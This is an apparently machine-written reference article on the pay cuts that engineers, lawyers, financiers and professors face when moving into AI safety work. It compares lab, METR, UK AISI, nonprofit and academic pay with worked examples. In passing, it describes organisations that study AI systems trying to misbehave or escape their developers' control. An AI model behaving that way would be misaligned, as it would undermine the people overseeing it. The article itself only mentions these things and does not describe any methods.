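# Pay Cuts and Financial Constraints for Experienced Professionals Moving into AI Safety

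## Employers, pay packages and what counts as a pay cut

AI safety work is research, engineering, policy or operations work meant to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. It includes testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, looking for signs that a model deceives its users, drafting rules for AI companies, and running organizations that do this work. Many people move into it from careers in software, law, finance or academia, and their pay often falls when they do. A pay cut here means how much less the new job pays than the best job the person would otherwise hold. Its size depends on the new employer, which parts of each pay package count, and what the person would have done instead.

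### Who pays for AI safety work

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Customers and investors fund their safety teams, as they do the rest of the company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $47 billion a year by the end of May 2026. Its stock-market listing that November brought its total raise to $119.5 billion, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). A lab can offer every part of a pay package. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists salary, equity, a retirement match, health insurance for dependants, 22 weeks of paid parental leave and $500 a month for wellness and time-saving services.

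Safety nonprofits are charities or similar bodies whose main work is AI safety. One of the best known is METR, which studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. METR is funded by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, plus a small technical contract with the European AI Office. It accepts free use of AI companies' models but no funding from the companies, and it turns down donations from frontier-lab employees. The package on METR's *Careers* page looks much like Anthropic's and includes a retirement match, medical, dental, vision and life insurance, 21 weeks of parental leave, and catered meals. It lacks one large item, equity, because a charity has no owners and so has no shares to give employees.

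Government institutes test or study advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so taxpayers pay its staff. It can offer a salary, a civil-service pension and good leave, but no shares.

Universities pay researchers out of tuition fees, public funding and research grants. Some of the grants come from the same donors who support the nonprofits. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $548,000 to METR in its 2025 round and $170,000 to a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. A university package consists of salary, pension and benefits, and tenured professors also get more job security than any of the other employers can offer.

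Some people have no employer and are funded by grants. *Career development and transition funding*, a programme run by the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, pays for independent study, unpaid internships, graduate degrees and periods of career exploration. Its examples of people it would support include a former senior machine-learning engineer who wants six months to study and explore options, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. The funder may change the amount if the grantee starts earning elsewhere. Grants come without employee benefits. In *Grantees how do you structure your finances and career*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether a $50,000 grant is worth less than a $50,000 salary, given that the grantee has to pay for health cover, disability insurance and retirement savings out of it, with no assurance of another grant the year after.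 In most cases it must be worth less. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it was an early source of money and staff for AI safety.)

### What a pay package contains

Base salary is fixed yearly cash pay, before bonus, equity and benefits. A bonus is additional cash that depends on the employee's results, the company's results, or both. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), an advertisement for a safety post, lists a bonus target of 15 percent of base salary, so someone with a base salary of $200,000 would get a $30,000 bonus if results were on target.

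Equity means shares, or rights to shares, that staff receive as part of their pay. At large technology companies it usually takes the form of restricted stock units (RSUs), which are rights to receive company shares, or their cash equivalent, at a specified future date (LexisNexis, *You Can Keep that RSU if You Leave*, 2025). Vesting is the schedule by which the shares become the employee's own. Carta's *Restricted stock units (RSU)* describes a schedule in which an employee receives nothing for the first twelve months, then a quarter of the grant at once, then the rest in monthly or quarterly instalments over three more years. Companies design the schedule this way to retain staff, because anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. The shares are taxed as income on the day they vest, and the employer must withhold the tax, according to NerdWallet's *Restricted Stock Units (RSUs)*.

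Equity is less certain than salary in other ways too. Private companies commonly make vesting depend on a sale of the company or a stock-market listing as well as on service, so employees may work for years without receiving any shares until one of those happens. Even after a listing, holders may be unable to sell all their shares immediately. When Anthropic listed, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity between them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). But staff, former staff, consultants and non-founder directors could sell at most 315 million shares on the first day, and lock-up agreements, which temporarily bar holders from selling, release the rest in stages over the following year (MarketWatch, 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*). Google DeepMind staff can receive publicly traded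 shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, but Alphabet grants them at its discretion, with no guarantees.

Employer pension contributions come on top of salary. In the United States, employers usually match what the employee pays in. METR matches contributions in full up to 8 percent of salary, so someone on $230,000 who pays in $18,400 gets another $18,400. In the British civil service, the employer pays 28.97 percent of salary however much the employee contributes. *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology advert for a non-technical post at the institute, lists a salary of £44,620 and a pension contribution of £12,926. The pension is a "defined benefit" scheme, which promises a retirement income set by a formula, so the contribution is only a rough guide to what the pension is worth to the employee.

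The top salary in AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a call for research scientists and engineers, is £145,000, made up of a "base" of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* makes clear that the allowance is ordinary salary, which arrives in the same paycheck and which staff can spend as they like. It therefore belongs in base salary for any comparison with another employer. Comparing only the £74,605 with an American base salary would leave out almost half the pay. The split does affect the pension, because AISI contributes 28.97 percent of the £74,605 alone, which is about £21,600, or 15 percent of the full salary.

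In pay comparisons, total compensation normally means base salary plus bonus, equity at a stated value and employer pension contributions. Benefits are the rest of the package, such as insurance, leave, meals and relocation money. They have real value but seldom a price, so most comparisons leave them out. Anthropic's donation match fits none of these categories. The company matches what an employee gives away one to one, on up to a quarter of the employee's equity grant. This adds nothing to household income, but an employee who already planned to give the shares away may value it highly.

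### Three measures of the same move

In an invented case, a senior engineer at a large technology company has a base salary of $220,000, a bonus of $40,000 and $200,000 of shares vesting each year. A safety nonprofit offers $230,000, with no bonus or equity. To keep the sums simple, neither employer pays into a pension, and the engineer is single and sells the shares on the day they vest.

| Measure | Old job | Nonprofit job | Change |
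|---|---|---|---|
| Base against base | $220,000 | $230,000 | up 4.5% |
| Total against total | $460,000 | $230,000 | down 50% |
| Take-home against take-home | about $335,900 | about $185,100 | down 45% |

Base salaries are the easiest to compare because employers advertise them. Anthropic's job advertisements give an expected base salary and mention equity, benefits and possible incentive pay without giving figures. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* follows its base range with the words "bonus + equity + benefits". Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, where many people look for safety jobs, lists a DeepMind safety post at $174,000 to $252,000 and doesn't mention bonus or equity in the salary line. A reader who compared that range with a nonprofit's salary would be comparing most of DeepMind's package with nearly all of the nonprofit's.

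Comparing total compensation in both jobs corrects this and shows that the engineer's small raise is a cut of half. Pensions can narrow the gap a little. If the nonprofit matched pension contributions on METR's terms and the old employer contributed nothing, the nonprofit's package would come to $248,400 and the cut would be 46 percent.

Take-home pay in the table is what remains after federal income tax at 2026 rates (IRS, 2025). It does not subtract state or payroll taxes. After the $16,100 standard deduction, the engineer has $443,900 of taxable income in the old job and owes about $124,100. In the nonprofit job, taxable income is $213,900 and the tax is about $44,900. The cut shrinks from 50 percent before tax to 45 percent after it because the last dollars earned are taxed at 35 percent in the old job and 32 percent in the new one.

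How much the engineer would feel the loss depends on what the household did with the shares. Suppose it lived on salary and bonus, used some of the shares to pay the tax on them, and saved the rest. The move would then reduce its spending money of about $205,500 a year by only 10 percent, but it would end its saving of about $130,400 a year unless the household spent less. A household that had used the shares to pay a mortgage would face the full 45 percent loss at once.

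### When the share price moves

The $200,000 in stock is the least certain number in the example. A grant of restricted stock units is a fixed number of shares, so its value changes with the share price. If the price halves, the old job pays $360,000 and the cut falls to 36 percent. If the shares become worthless, the old job pays $260,000 and the cut is 11.5 percent. If the price doubles, the cut is 65 percent.

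Share prices can move substantially within days. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in the November listing; they opened at $111.50 on the Wednesday and closed at $88.30 on the Friday, according to MarketWatch. On 4 December they reached a record $124.17 before falling to $114.44 the same morning, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). If the invented engineer's $200,000 had been Anthropic stock at the opening price, the cut from moving to the nonprofit would have been 45 percent on that Friday and 52 percent at the December peak, with no change to either job. Any percentage that includes equity should therefore be given with a date and share price.

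### Shares left behind

Unvested shares are easy to count twice when calculating a pay cut. Suppose the engineer's $200,000 a year in shares comes from a four-year grant of $800,000, now half vested. The $400,000 forfeited by leaving is the next two years of vesting, which the yearly comparison of $460,000 with $230,000 already includes.

The unvested balance shows how long the high pay would have lasted. If the employer makes no further grants, the old job pays $460,000 a year for two more years and $260,000 a year after that. Over four years the engineer would have earned $1.44 million by staying and earns $920,000 by leaving, a cut of 36 percent. If new grants keep arriving at the old rate, the cut stays at 50 percent, but few employees know which case to expect.

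The departure date can also greatly affect the size of the pay cut. For example, an engineer on the same pay who joined eleven months ago might receive no shares until the end of the first year, then receive them monthly. Staying another month would bring $200,000 of shares, nearly all of it for work already done. The old job would pay about $643,000 in total over the next twelve months, so leaving now means a first-year cut of 64 percent, compared with 50 percent if the engineer waits a month.

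### Which job to compare with

The comparison so far has been with the job the engineer is leaving, where the pay is known. That is the right comparison if the engineer would otherwise stay in that job at that pay. Mid-career people often would not, and the cut should then be measured against what they would otherwise have earned. If the engineer was about to be promoted to a job paying $520,000, the cut is 56 percent. If a frontier lab has offered $800,000 (again an invented figure), the cut is 71 percent, even though the engineer has never earned that much.

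An actual lab offer is a fair comparison. A hypothetical one is more doubtful, because labs turn down many applicants with good résumés. Someone who puts the chance of a lab offer at one in four, and would otherwise keep the old job, could use a weighted average: a quarter of the lab's $800,000 plus three quarters of the old job's $460,000, or $545,000. If an engineer could get the lab job but would refuse it on principle, the lab's pay does not count under the definition used here, since the engineer would never hold the job. Some people will find that too strict and think the lab offer measures the sacrifice better, because the engineer has turned down real money.

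Elizabeth Barnes, founder of the nonprofit METR, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, and that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree as pay at AI companies rises. METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". Even if that is true, a candidate with a lab offer can still face a large cut in total compensation.

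The comparison job can also pay less than the old one. If the engineer has just been laid off and their best other offer is $200,000 in total compensation, the nonprofit's $230,000 is a 15 percent raise, even though it is half of what they earned last year.

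## What safety nonprofits, government institutes and universities pay

Outside the frontier labs, advertised salaries for AI safety work in 2026 range from $110,000 for an entry-level operations job in San Francisco to nearly $580,000 for a security investigator in Berkeley. Junior civil servants and university researchers can earn well under $110,000.

Most of these numbers come from job adverts and tax filings. California, where many safety nonprofits have their offices, has required employers with 15 or more staff to state a pay range in each advert since 2023. US charities must file an annual return, Form 990, which lists their officers and best-paid staff and what each earned. Adverts are up to date, but the ranges can be very wide, and outsiders don't know where in the range a new hire's salary falls. The filings give actual pay, but they are a year or two out of date.

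### METR's advertised salaries

METR's adverts for technical staff go back about three years, over which the posted figures rose a good deal.

| Role | Advertised | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research engineer or scientist | about 2023–24 | $158,000–$276,000 |
| Research scientist | about 2023–24 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| Research engineer | about 2023–24 | $180,000–$420,000 |
| Lead for evaluation tasks | about 2023–24 | $209,000–$555,000 |
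| Senior research engineer or scientist | November 2025 | $257,795–$450,885 |
| Member of technical staff, research | early 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| Member of technical staff | by June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 |
| Member of technical staff, cyberforensics | August–September 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 |

The oldest adverts are undated. METR's *ML Research Engineer/Scientist*, the first in the table, refers to Anthropic's "recent" Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, so it was probably written in the months after that.

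The first and last rows are for different jobs, so they don't show that METR's minimum salary rose two and a half times. The first was for someone with a machine-learning publication or professional experience with large models. The last, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, is for someone who has investigated severe security incidents from start to finish and can spend up to several weeks at a time inside a frontier lab, working out what its AI agents did. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a scathing commentary on the advert, gave the same salary range on 2 September. Researchers got no matching rise that summer, since METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* was still listed at $286,000 to $503,000 in August. The forensics range looks more like a band for senior security staff, because METR's *Chief Information Security Officer* has the same one.

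The bottom of METR's pay range for research roles has risen, but the top has not clearly risen. The ranges in the four older adverts started at $209,000 or less. *Member of Technical Staff*, the mid-2026 research advert, starts at $285,548, which is 37 percent above the highest of those minimums, and goes up to $503,116. The older adverts offered research engineers up to $420,000, but offered up to $555,000 to a person who would recruit and lead a team building tests for dangerous capabilities. Some of the increase in the minimum may reflect a change in whom METR wants to hire, because the 2026 advert merges several earlier research roles into one and asks for an experienced researcher or engineer who can lead large projects.

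The nearest thing to a like-for-like comparison covers only a few months. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advert listed $250,000 to $450,000 in early 2026, and the later advert listed $285,548 to $503,116. In both, METR tells people who had applied for the earlier research roles not to apply again, so they appear to be versions of the same posting. If so, METR raised the bottom of the range by 14 percent and the top by 12 percent. But in the later version METR was hiring mainly for people to run evaluations, so the work may have changed slightly.

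In one copy of the research advert, METR also says it is open to paying "much higher than this stated range" for very experienced and exceptional researchers.

### Operations jobs at METR

People who move into AI safety from law, finance or management often go into operations, the legal, financial, hiring and office work that keeps an organization running. METR pays its senior operations staff about as much as its software engineers. When it had roughly 20 employees, it offered $275,000 to $315,000 for a head of people, or about $180,000 to $240,000 for a less senior candidate (METR's *Head of People*). At about 25 employees, it offered $240,558 to $318,138 for a software engineer with at least seven years' experience (METR's *Senior Software Engineer*). Researchers could earn far more, so technical and operations pay differed mainly at the highest pay levels.

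Operations pay has risen too. An older METR advert for a *Head of Operations* listed $209,000 to $276,000. In August 2025, its advert for a *Director of Operations*, who would manage about five people across legal, finance, IT and recruiting, listed $296,464 to $340,934. If the two jobs are roughly the same, the bottom of the range rose by 42 percent and the top by 24 percent. METR also offered $10,000 for referring the successful candidate and wrote that it had a "significant gap" in people management, which is fairly encouraging for managers with no background in AI.

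By August 2026 METR's *System Administrator* advert offered $260,937 to $471,969 for managing staff accounts, laptops and IT security. The maximum is well above the 2025 maximum for the director of operations. It's unclear why the range is so wide, but METR might be willing to hire either a competent administrator or a very senior infrastructure engineer, and pay them quite differently.

Job boards can also leave old adverts up. The director of operations advert was still on one board in April 2026, eight months after METR posted it. METR may have struggled to fill the job, or nobody may have taken the listing down. The same board lists METR's headcount as five, when the real number was several times that.

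### What METR paid in 2024

METR's tax filing for 2024 gives actual pay to compare with the adverts. The most that METR itself paid anyone that year was $243,560, to a member of its technical staff, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which republishes the filing's main figures.

This understates some people's income. Six of the eleven paid people in the filing also received money from a related organization, which the filing lists in a separate column. Barnes earned $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from the related organization, or $248,374 in all. For four of the six, including Barnes, the related organization paid around 30 to 33 percent of the total, which would be consistent with a move from its payroll to METR's about a third of the way through the year. Adding the two columns raises the highest pay to $268,462.

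That is still far below the $420,000 and $555,000 in adverts from around the same time. Charities must list their five best-paid employees as well as their officers on Form 990, so anyone who worked at METR for all of 2024 on $400,000 should be listed. Somebody hired in the autumn on that salary might not be, because the form records pay received during the calendar year, not the annual rate. But most likely METR was willing to pay those sums to an exceptional candidate and, in 2024, mostly didn't. A professional considering a move should probably not budget on the top half of a posted range before seeing an offer.

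The filing also shows that METR's pay varied little. Counting both columns, ten of the eleven people earned between about $216,000 and $268,000. Chris Painter, who was then on the policy staff and is now METR's president, earned the second-highest total, $251,679. That was slightly more than Barnes earned for running the organization.

It is unclear whether METR's actual pay has since risen as fast as its advertised pay. ProPublica's page has only the 2024 return, which predates every dated advert in the table above.

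### What "competitive with top AI labs" leaves out

METR's claim that its base salaries compete with those of top AI labs is plausible. The DeepMind safety post mentioned in the previous section had a base range of $174,000 to $252,000, and METR's mid-2026 research range starts above $252,000. This comparison is only weak support for the claim, because it relies on one post that may have been aimed at less experienced people.

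The claim covers only base salary. The range in METR's research advert "applies to the base salary for this role", and the advert offers no bonus or equity.

How much this matters depends on the person's previous job. The invented engineer in the last section earned $460,000 in total compensation, including $220,000 in base salary. At the bottom of METR's mid-2026 research salary range, that engineer's base salary would rise by 30 percent but total compensation would fall by 38 percent. At the top, total compensation would rise by 9 percent, even without shares.

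### Whether METR lacks money or people

In the summer of 2026 Barnes told Business Insider that METR's main constraint was people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that Barnes wanted a team many times larger and could raise the money for it but not find the staff. METR then had 35 people and was advertising jobs at up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage was already limiting how many questions the team could study.

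METR's 2024 accounts fit this. It took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million. The $5.4 million left over would have paid about ten more researchers $500,000 each for a year. But it was also all of METR's net assets, about eight months of spending, so a cautious manager might not have wanted to commit it to salaries.

Barnes's own forum post, described in the previous section, named fundraising as a partial limit on recruiting. The two statements may both be true. METR can apparently raise enough to pay many more people at its current rates, but it may not be able to raise enough to match the lab equity that the people it most wants would receive. An employer in that position is short of people at the pay it can offer, and whether to call this a lack of people or a lack of money is partly a matter of preference.

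Low pay is probably not the only obstacle to hiring, though. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) found a shortage of qualified people across the organizations that might audit AI companies. A Massachusetts bill would require yearly compliance audits and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, and too few people have the skills to do that much auditing. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one." Higher salaries would help one auditor hire from another, or from a lab, but they would do much less to increase the total number of qualified people in the short run, because training takes time.

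In the interview that 金融界 summarized, Painter suggested that more lab employees might join METR if governments set up a clear system of oversight, even though METR's pay, which is close to the companies', doesn't include stock. If that's right, some lab staff would give up equity for a job with more official backing. But Painter is trying to recruit these people and is guessing at their motives.

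The shortage gives experienced applicants a better chance of being able to negotiate, but METR still looks for more than a good résumé. Its hiring process can include a coding test, a take-home task, technical interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, which METR pays for where visa rules allow.

### Smaller nonprofits

METR's 2026 salaries are not typical of the whole nonprofit sector. In April 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, advertised an entry-level operations job at $110,000 to $160,000 plus benefits (*Operations Generalist*, 2026). The top of that range is $20,000 below the bottom of the junior band METR had offered for its people role. The jobs differ in seniority, but a mid-career professional with no record in the field may well be offered only entry-level jobs.

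The Center for AI Safety, also in San Francisco, does research, works on safety standards and helps bring new researchers into the field. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another republished tax filing, lists 2024 pay of $321,000 for the executive director, $213,000 for a policy lead, $192,000 for a research engineer and $168,000 for a director in operations. The policy lead earned more than the research engineer, as Painter earned more than most of METR's technical staff, but two people in senior posts are too few to show that policy staff generally earn more. Form 990 leaves out nearly everyone below the top, so it wouldn't show what a junior policy analyst earns at either place.

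Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are trying to misbehave, paid its chief scientist $323,000 in 2024 and $322,000 the year before, according to Lucidodata's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. The same filing lists a member of technical staff at $146,000, but that person left in July, so the figure covers seven months and is equivalent to about $250,000 a year.

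The filings suggest that senior people at these three organizations typically earned between $170,000 and $325,000 in 2024, in technical and non-technical roles alike. The head of the Center for AI Safety earned about a quarter more than the head of METR. METR's head may now earn more, if METR's later job adverts are a fair guide to its actual pay.

Republished filings can contain errors of their own. The Lucidodata page for the Center for AI Safety lists the charity's total expenses as $0, which can't be right because its executive director is paid $321,000. The original return is a safer source for important figures.

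Tax filings also show job applicants roughly how long an employer could go on paying them. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows revenue of $22,100 in 2024 against expenses of $2.92 million. Redwood also had assets of $6.56 million, enough for a little over two years at that rate of spending. METR had much higher income but only enough in hand for eight months of spending. Someone leaving a secure job for either organization would want to ask what donors had promised since the filings.

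### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute's top technical salary is £145,000, more than three times the £44,620 it offers a pay and reward lead. Most of the gap comes from a technical allowance, without which the top salary would be about 1.7 times the lead's. The £145,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a lawyer or finance manager would earn at the institute in a post without the allowance.

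At $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is $188,500, about two thirds of the bottom of METR's mid-2026 research range. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's advantage, because housing in Berkeley is expensive and the British civil service contributes far more to its employees' pensions.

In the United States, most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. The government adds a percentage based on local labour costs, with the highest percentage around San Francisco. But the law caps the total at the salary for level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior officials. The cap was $195,200 in 2025. In Washington and San Francisco, several of the top steps in grade 15 reach the cap, so employees at those steps all earn the same. Some agencies have special scales or hiring powers that let them pay more.

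The hypothetical engineer earning $460,000 would take a 58 percent pay cut in a federal job at the cap, and a 59 percent cut in the best-paid technical job at the UK institute. The two governments set pay differently, but their maximums are almost the same. Both are far below the research salaries at METR, which competes for many of the same people.

### Universities and independent grants

University pay depends heavily on the rank at which someone enters. An engineer or lawyer without a doctorate who wants to do academic research on AI safety may have to begin as a graduate student. The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, one of the better-known awards, paid $37,000 a year in 2025. Someone with a doctorate might start as a postdoctoral researcher, a temporary early-career post. Many American universities base postdoctoral pay on the National Institutes of Health scale,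 which started at $62,232 in 2025. Industry experience doesn't raise a graduate stipend, so the most senior people take the largest pay cut.

The $50,000 grant in the forum question about grantees' finances falls between those two figures. It is less than half the minimum Transluce offers for an entry-level job, even before the grantee pays for benefits. A grant can still make sense for someone who needs six months to retrain and then expects a salary. As a yearly income, it would be 11 percent of the hypothetical engineer's previous total compensation.

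## What engineers, lawyers, financiers and professors give up

A senior engineer who leaves a large technology company for a safety nonprofit will often get a higher base salary but much lower total compensation. A partner in a large law firm will lose most of their income in almost any safety job, while a university professor may well get a raise. The gap also depends on the safety job, and two of METR's adverts give reasonable comparisons. Engineers and professors could apply for METR's mid-2026 research post, which starts at $285,548. Lawyers and financiers could apply to be director of operations, a job that covers legal and finance work and started at $296,464 in August 2025.

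Both salaries are high for a safety nonprofit, so many people would face larger cuts than these. But the comparisons use the bottom of each range, and some people would negotiate more and face smaller cuts. The sums are before tax and assume that the person would otherwise have stayed in the old job. They also leave out employer pension contributions, which most of the figures for the old jobs don't include. METR's pension match would raise its figure by up to 8 percent.

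### Engineers

At Google, a "staff" engineer ranks one step above a senior engineer, and people with ten or more years' experience often hold the title. *Staff Software Engineer, Developer AI* (2026), a California job advert, lists a base salary of $207,000 to $301,000, a bonus target of 20 percent, and equity of unstated value. The midpoint of the base range is $254,000, and an on-target bonus would bring cash pay to $304,800. METR's $285,548 is 12 percent above that base and 6 percent below that cash total.

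The rest of the gap is equity. If the engineer receives $200,000 of shares a year, like the invented engineer in the earlier examples, the old job pays $504,800 and the cut is 43 percent. Someone paid the midpoint of METR's range, $394,332, would earn more than at Google only if the Google shares were worth less than about $90,000 a year.

Even base pay can fall for people one rank higher. Google's April 2026 advert for a *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Climate Resilience and Sustainability* lists $262,000 to $365,000 before bonus and equity. METR's minimum is 9 percent below the middle of that range.

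Total pay is harder to find than base pay, but listed US companies generally have to publish the total for their median employee. Meta (2026) reported $388,200 for 2025, which would make the move to METR a 26 percent cut. That median covers all Meta's staff worldwide, including recruiters, recent graduates and people in countries where pay is lower, so an engineer in California with fifteen years' experience probably earns a good deal more. *Here's How Much Google Software Engineers, Product Managers, and Data Scientists Make* (Shibu, 2025) reports a median "salary" of $331,894 at Google in 2024. That figure almost certainly includes shares, because the same article gives $340,000 as the highest base salary for Google's software engineers.

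Meta's median also values shares at their price on the day of the grant, which can be very different from their price when they vest. Meta granted its finance chief, Susan Li, stock worth $16.7 million in 2025, but the shares that vested for Li that year were worth $54.3 million. An investment in Meta lost 64 percent of its value in 2022, then grew to about five and a half times its end-of-2022 value by the end of 2025. An engineer who joined at the end of 2022 with $400,000 of shares vesting over four years would have been granted $100,000 a year. By the end of 2025, each year's shares would have been worth roughly $550,000, and an engineer who left then would have given up the last year of them. Staying would not have kept pay that high for long, though, because companies usually set new grants in dollars and convert them to shares at the new price.

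Large companies also tend to make new share grants before the old ones finish vesting. At the end of 2025 Li held unvested shares from six yearly grants, worth about $84 million, more than four times Li's total compensation for the year. Those shares vest each quarter only while Li stays at Meta. On a much smaller scale, an engineer who receives a new $200,000 four-year grant every year would forfeit between $300,000 and $500,000 in unvested shares whenever they left. If they waited another year, $200,000 of shares would vest, but the next grant would replace them. The unvested shares are pay for future work, which the yearly comparison already counts.

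### Lawyers

Large American law firms pay associates, lawyers who are not yet partners, on a scale that rises with each year of experience. *BigLaw boosts bonuses, pay for associates creating new market rate* (Henderson, 2026) gives the going rate in November 2026 as $235,000 for first-year lawyers and $455,000 for senior associates. Cravath, Swaine & Moore, a New York firm whose scale many others copy, adds a year-end bonus of up to $115,000 and a special bonus of up to $40,000. A senior associate there can earn up to $610,000. METR's $296,464 would be 35 percent less than the base salary and 51 percent less than the total. Larson Maddox (2026), a recruiter, put an eighth-year associate's total at $595,000 because it used the previous year's bonuses.

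Only some firms pay this much. Milbank, another New York firm, announced the new scale on 2 June, and more than a dozen others had adopted it within two weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Latest Associate Pay Raises Reflect Start of ‘Prestige Law’ Era* (2026). A lawyer at a small firm or in a government office would usually give up much less.

The scale stops at the eighth year, and by the fifteenth most lawyers at these firms have become partners or left. Non-equity partners, who have the title but don't own part of the firm, earn about $558,000 on average, according to JD Journal's *New Report Reveals Partner Compensation Trends Across Firm Sizes* (2025), a summary of a recruiter's report. They would take a 47 percent cut. The recruiter's figures may predate 2025, though, because the average for all partners, $1.4 million after a 26 percent rise since 2022, is identical to the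 one in an earlier survey, Major, Lindsey & Africa's *Law Firm Partner Compensation Increases by 26% Since 2022* (2024).

Equity partners own their firm and share its profits instead of drawing a salary. In the hundred US firms with the highest revenue, the average share was $3,588,162 in 2025, according to Above the Law's *2025 Was Hella Profitable For Biglaw* (2026). In the next hundred, it was $1,207,826, according to Above the Law's *The Am Law 200* (2026). Moving to METR would cut the average partner's income by 92 percent in the first group and 75 percent in the second. New partners usually earn well below the average, so these percentages fit someone with twenty years' experience better than someone with ten.

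In Britain the gap is wider still. Clifford Chance (2026), one of the largest London firms, reported profit of £2.3 million per equity partner for the year to April 2026. That is up 87 percent from ten years earlier, when it was £1.23 million according to the Law Gazette, while prices rose 41 percent. A lawyer at the UK AI Security Institute would probably not get the technical allowance, so the £74,605 base of its top technical salary is a rough guide to senior non-technical pay there. The partner would take a 97 percent cut on that salary, or 94 percent on the full £145,000. Even newly qualified lawyers at the leading British firms earn more than the institute's top technical salary, at £150,000 according to Canadian Lawyer's *US firms muscle Magic Circle firms off list of London’s highest-earning firms*.

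Senior associates also give up the chance of becoming partners. If an associate on $610,000 has a one-in-four chance of an equity partnership worth $1.2 million a year, and would otherwise go on earning the same, their expected pay is about $760,000 and the pay cut grows from 51 percent to 61 percent. The odds vary a lot between firms. Associates who don't make partner often have to leave, sometimes for lower-paid work, which would make their true cut smaller.

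Equity partners have capital in the firm. PwC's *2025 Partner Management Report* (2025), a survey of law firms, covers how much new partners pay to buy in and how much capital partners keep in the business. The firm normally returns a partner's capital when they leave, so it is not part of the pay cut. But a partner who borrowed to buy in may have to repay the bank before the firm returns the capital, just as their income drops.

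Law firms generally pay year-end bonuses only to associates who are still employed on the day of payment, so a senior associate who left Cravath before then could miss up to $155,000 for a year already worked.

### Financiers

Wall Street bonuses averaged $246,900 in 2025, up 6 percent from 2024 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Wall Street bonuses hit an all-time record in 2025*). Salary and bonus together averaged $505,677 in New York's securities industry in 2024 (Caproasia 2026). The 6 percent rise implies an average 2024 bonus of about $233,000, which leaves roughly $273,000 of salary, though the two averages may not count bonuses in the same year. For someone earning these 2024 averages, moving to METR as director of operations would raise base salary by about 9 percent but cut total compensation by 41 percent. Engineers show the same pattern, except that they lose mainly shares rather than bonuses.

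The industry-wide average is a poor guide to senior pay because assistants and compliance staff pull it down, while a few very large bonuses pull it up. Most hedge funds and quantitative trading firms, which trade using mathematical models, are private and publish little about pay. The cut would be 71 percent for someone earning twice the industry average and 85 percent for someone earning $2 million. A quantitative trader who can do machine-learning research might take a much smaller cut in METR's research post, which pays up to $503,116, almost the industry average.

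Bonuses also rise and fall with profits. The 2025 bonuses followed a rise of more than 30 percent in Wall Street's profits, according to Real Estate In-Depth's *Average Wall Street Bonus Rose 6% to $246,900 in 2025* (2026), and Lichtenberg reported a worse outlook for 2026. Because 2025 was a record year, average bonuses over several years would be a fairer baseline for measuring the pay cut.

Banks commonly hold back part of a senior employee's bonus and pay it over the following years, in cash or shares. Someone who resigns usually forfeits whatever is still unpaid, although the rules differ between employers and some banks make an exception for people who go into government. If a banker gets a $300,000 bonus each year and the bank pays $120,000 of it over the next three years in equal instalments, then just after a bonus round the bank owes $120,000 from the latest bonus, $80,000 from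 the one before and $40,000 from the one before that. Leaving then would cost the banker the full $240,000.

Unlike an engineer's unvested shares, that money is for work the banker has already done. The $240,000 is an additional one-off loss if the yearly comparison counts each $300,000 bonus in full when the bank awards it, but it is already included if the comparison counts only the cash that arrives each year. A rival bank will often compensate a new recruit for forfeited bonuses, but a charity is unlikely to.

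### Professors

Full professors, who hold the highest ordinary academic rank, earned an average of $172,101 (men) and $150,245 (women) at American institutions in 2025–26, according to a survey in the American Association of University Professors' *The Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026). METR's research post would pay 66 percent more than the men's average and 90 percent more than the women's. Including pensions would change these gaps little, because universities spend an average of $13,281 a year on retirement for each faculty member they cover, about the same share of a full professor's salary as METR's retirement match.

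Part of the raise comes from working more months. American surveys, such as the one by CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel officers, usually give academic salaries for nine or ten months of the year. Some professors earn more in the summer from grants or teaching. If a professor already earned the nine-month rate all year, the averages would become about $229,000 and $200,000, and the raises would fall to 24 and 43 percent.

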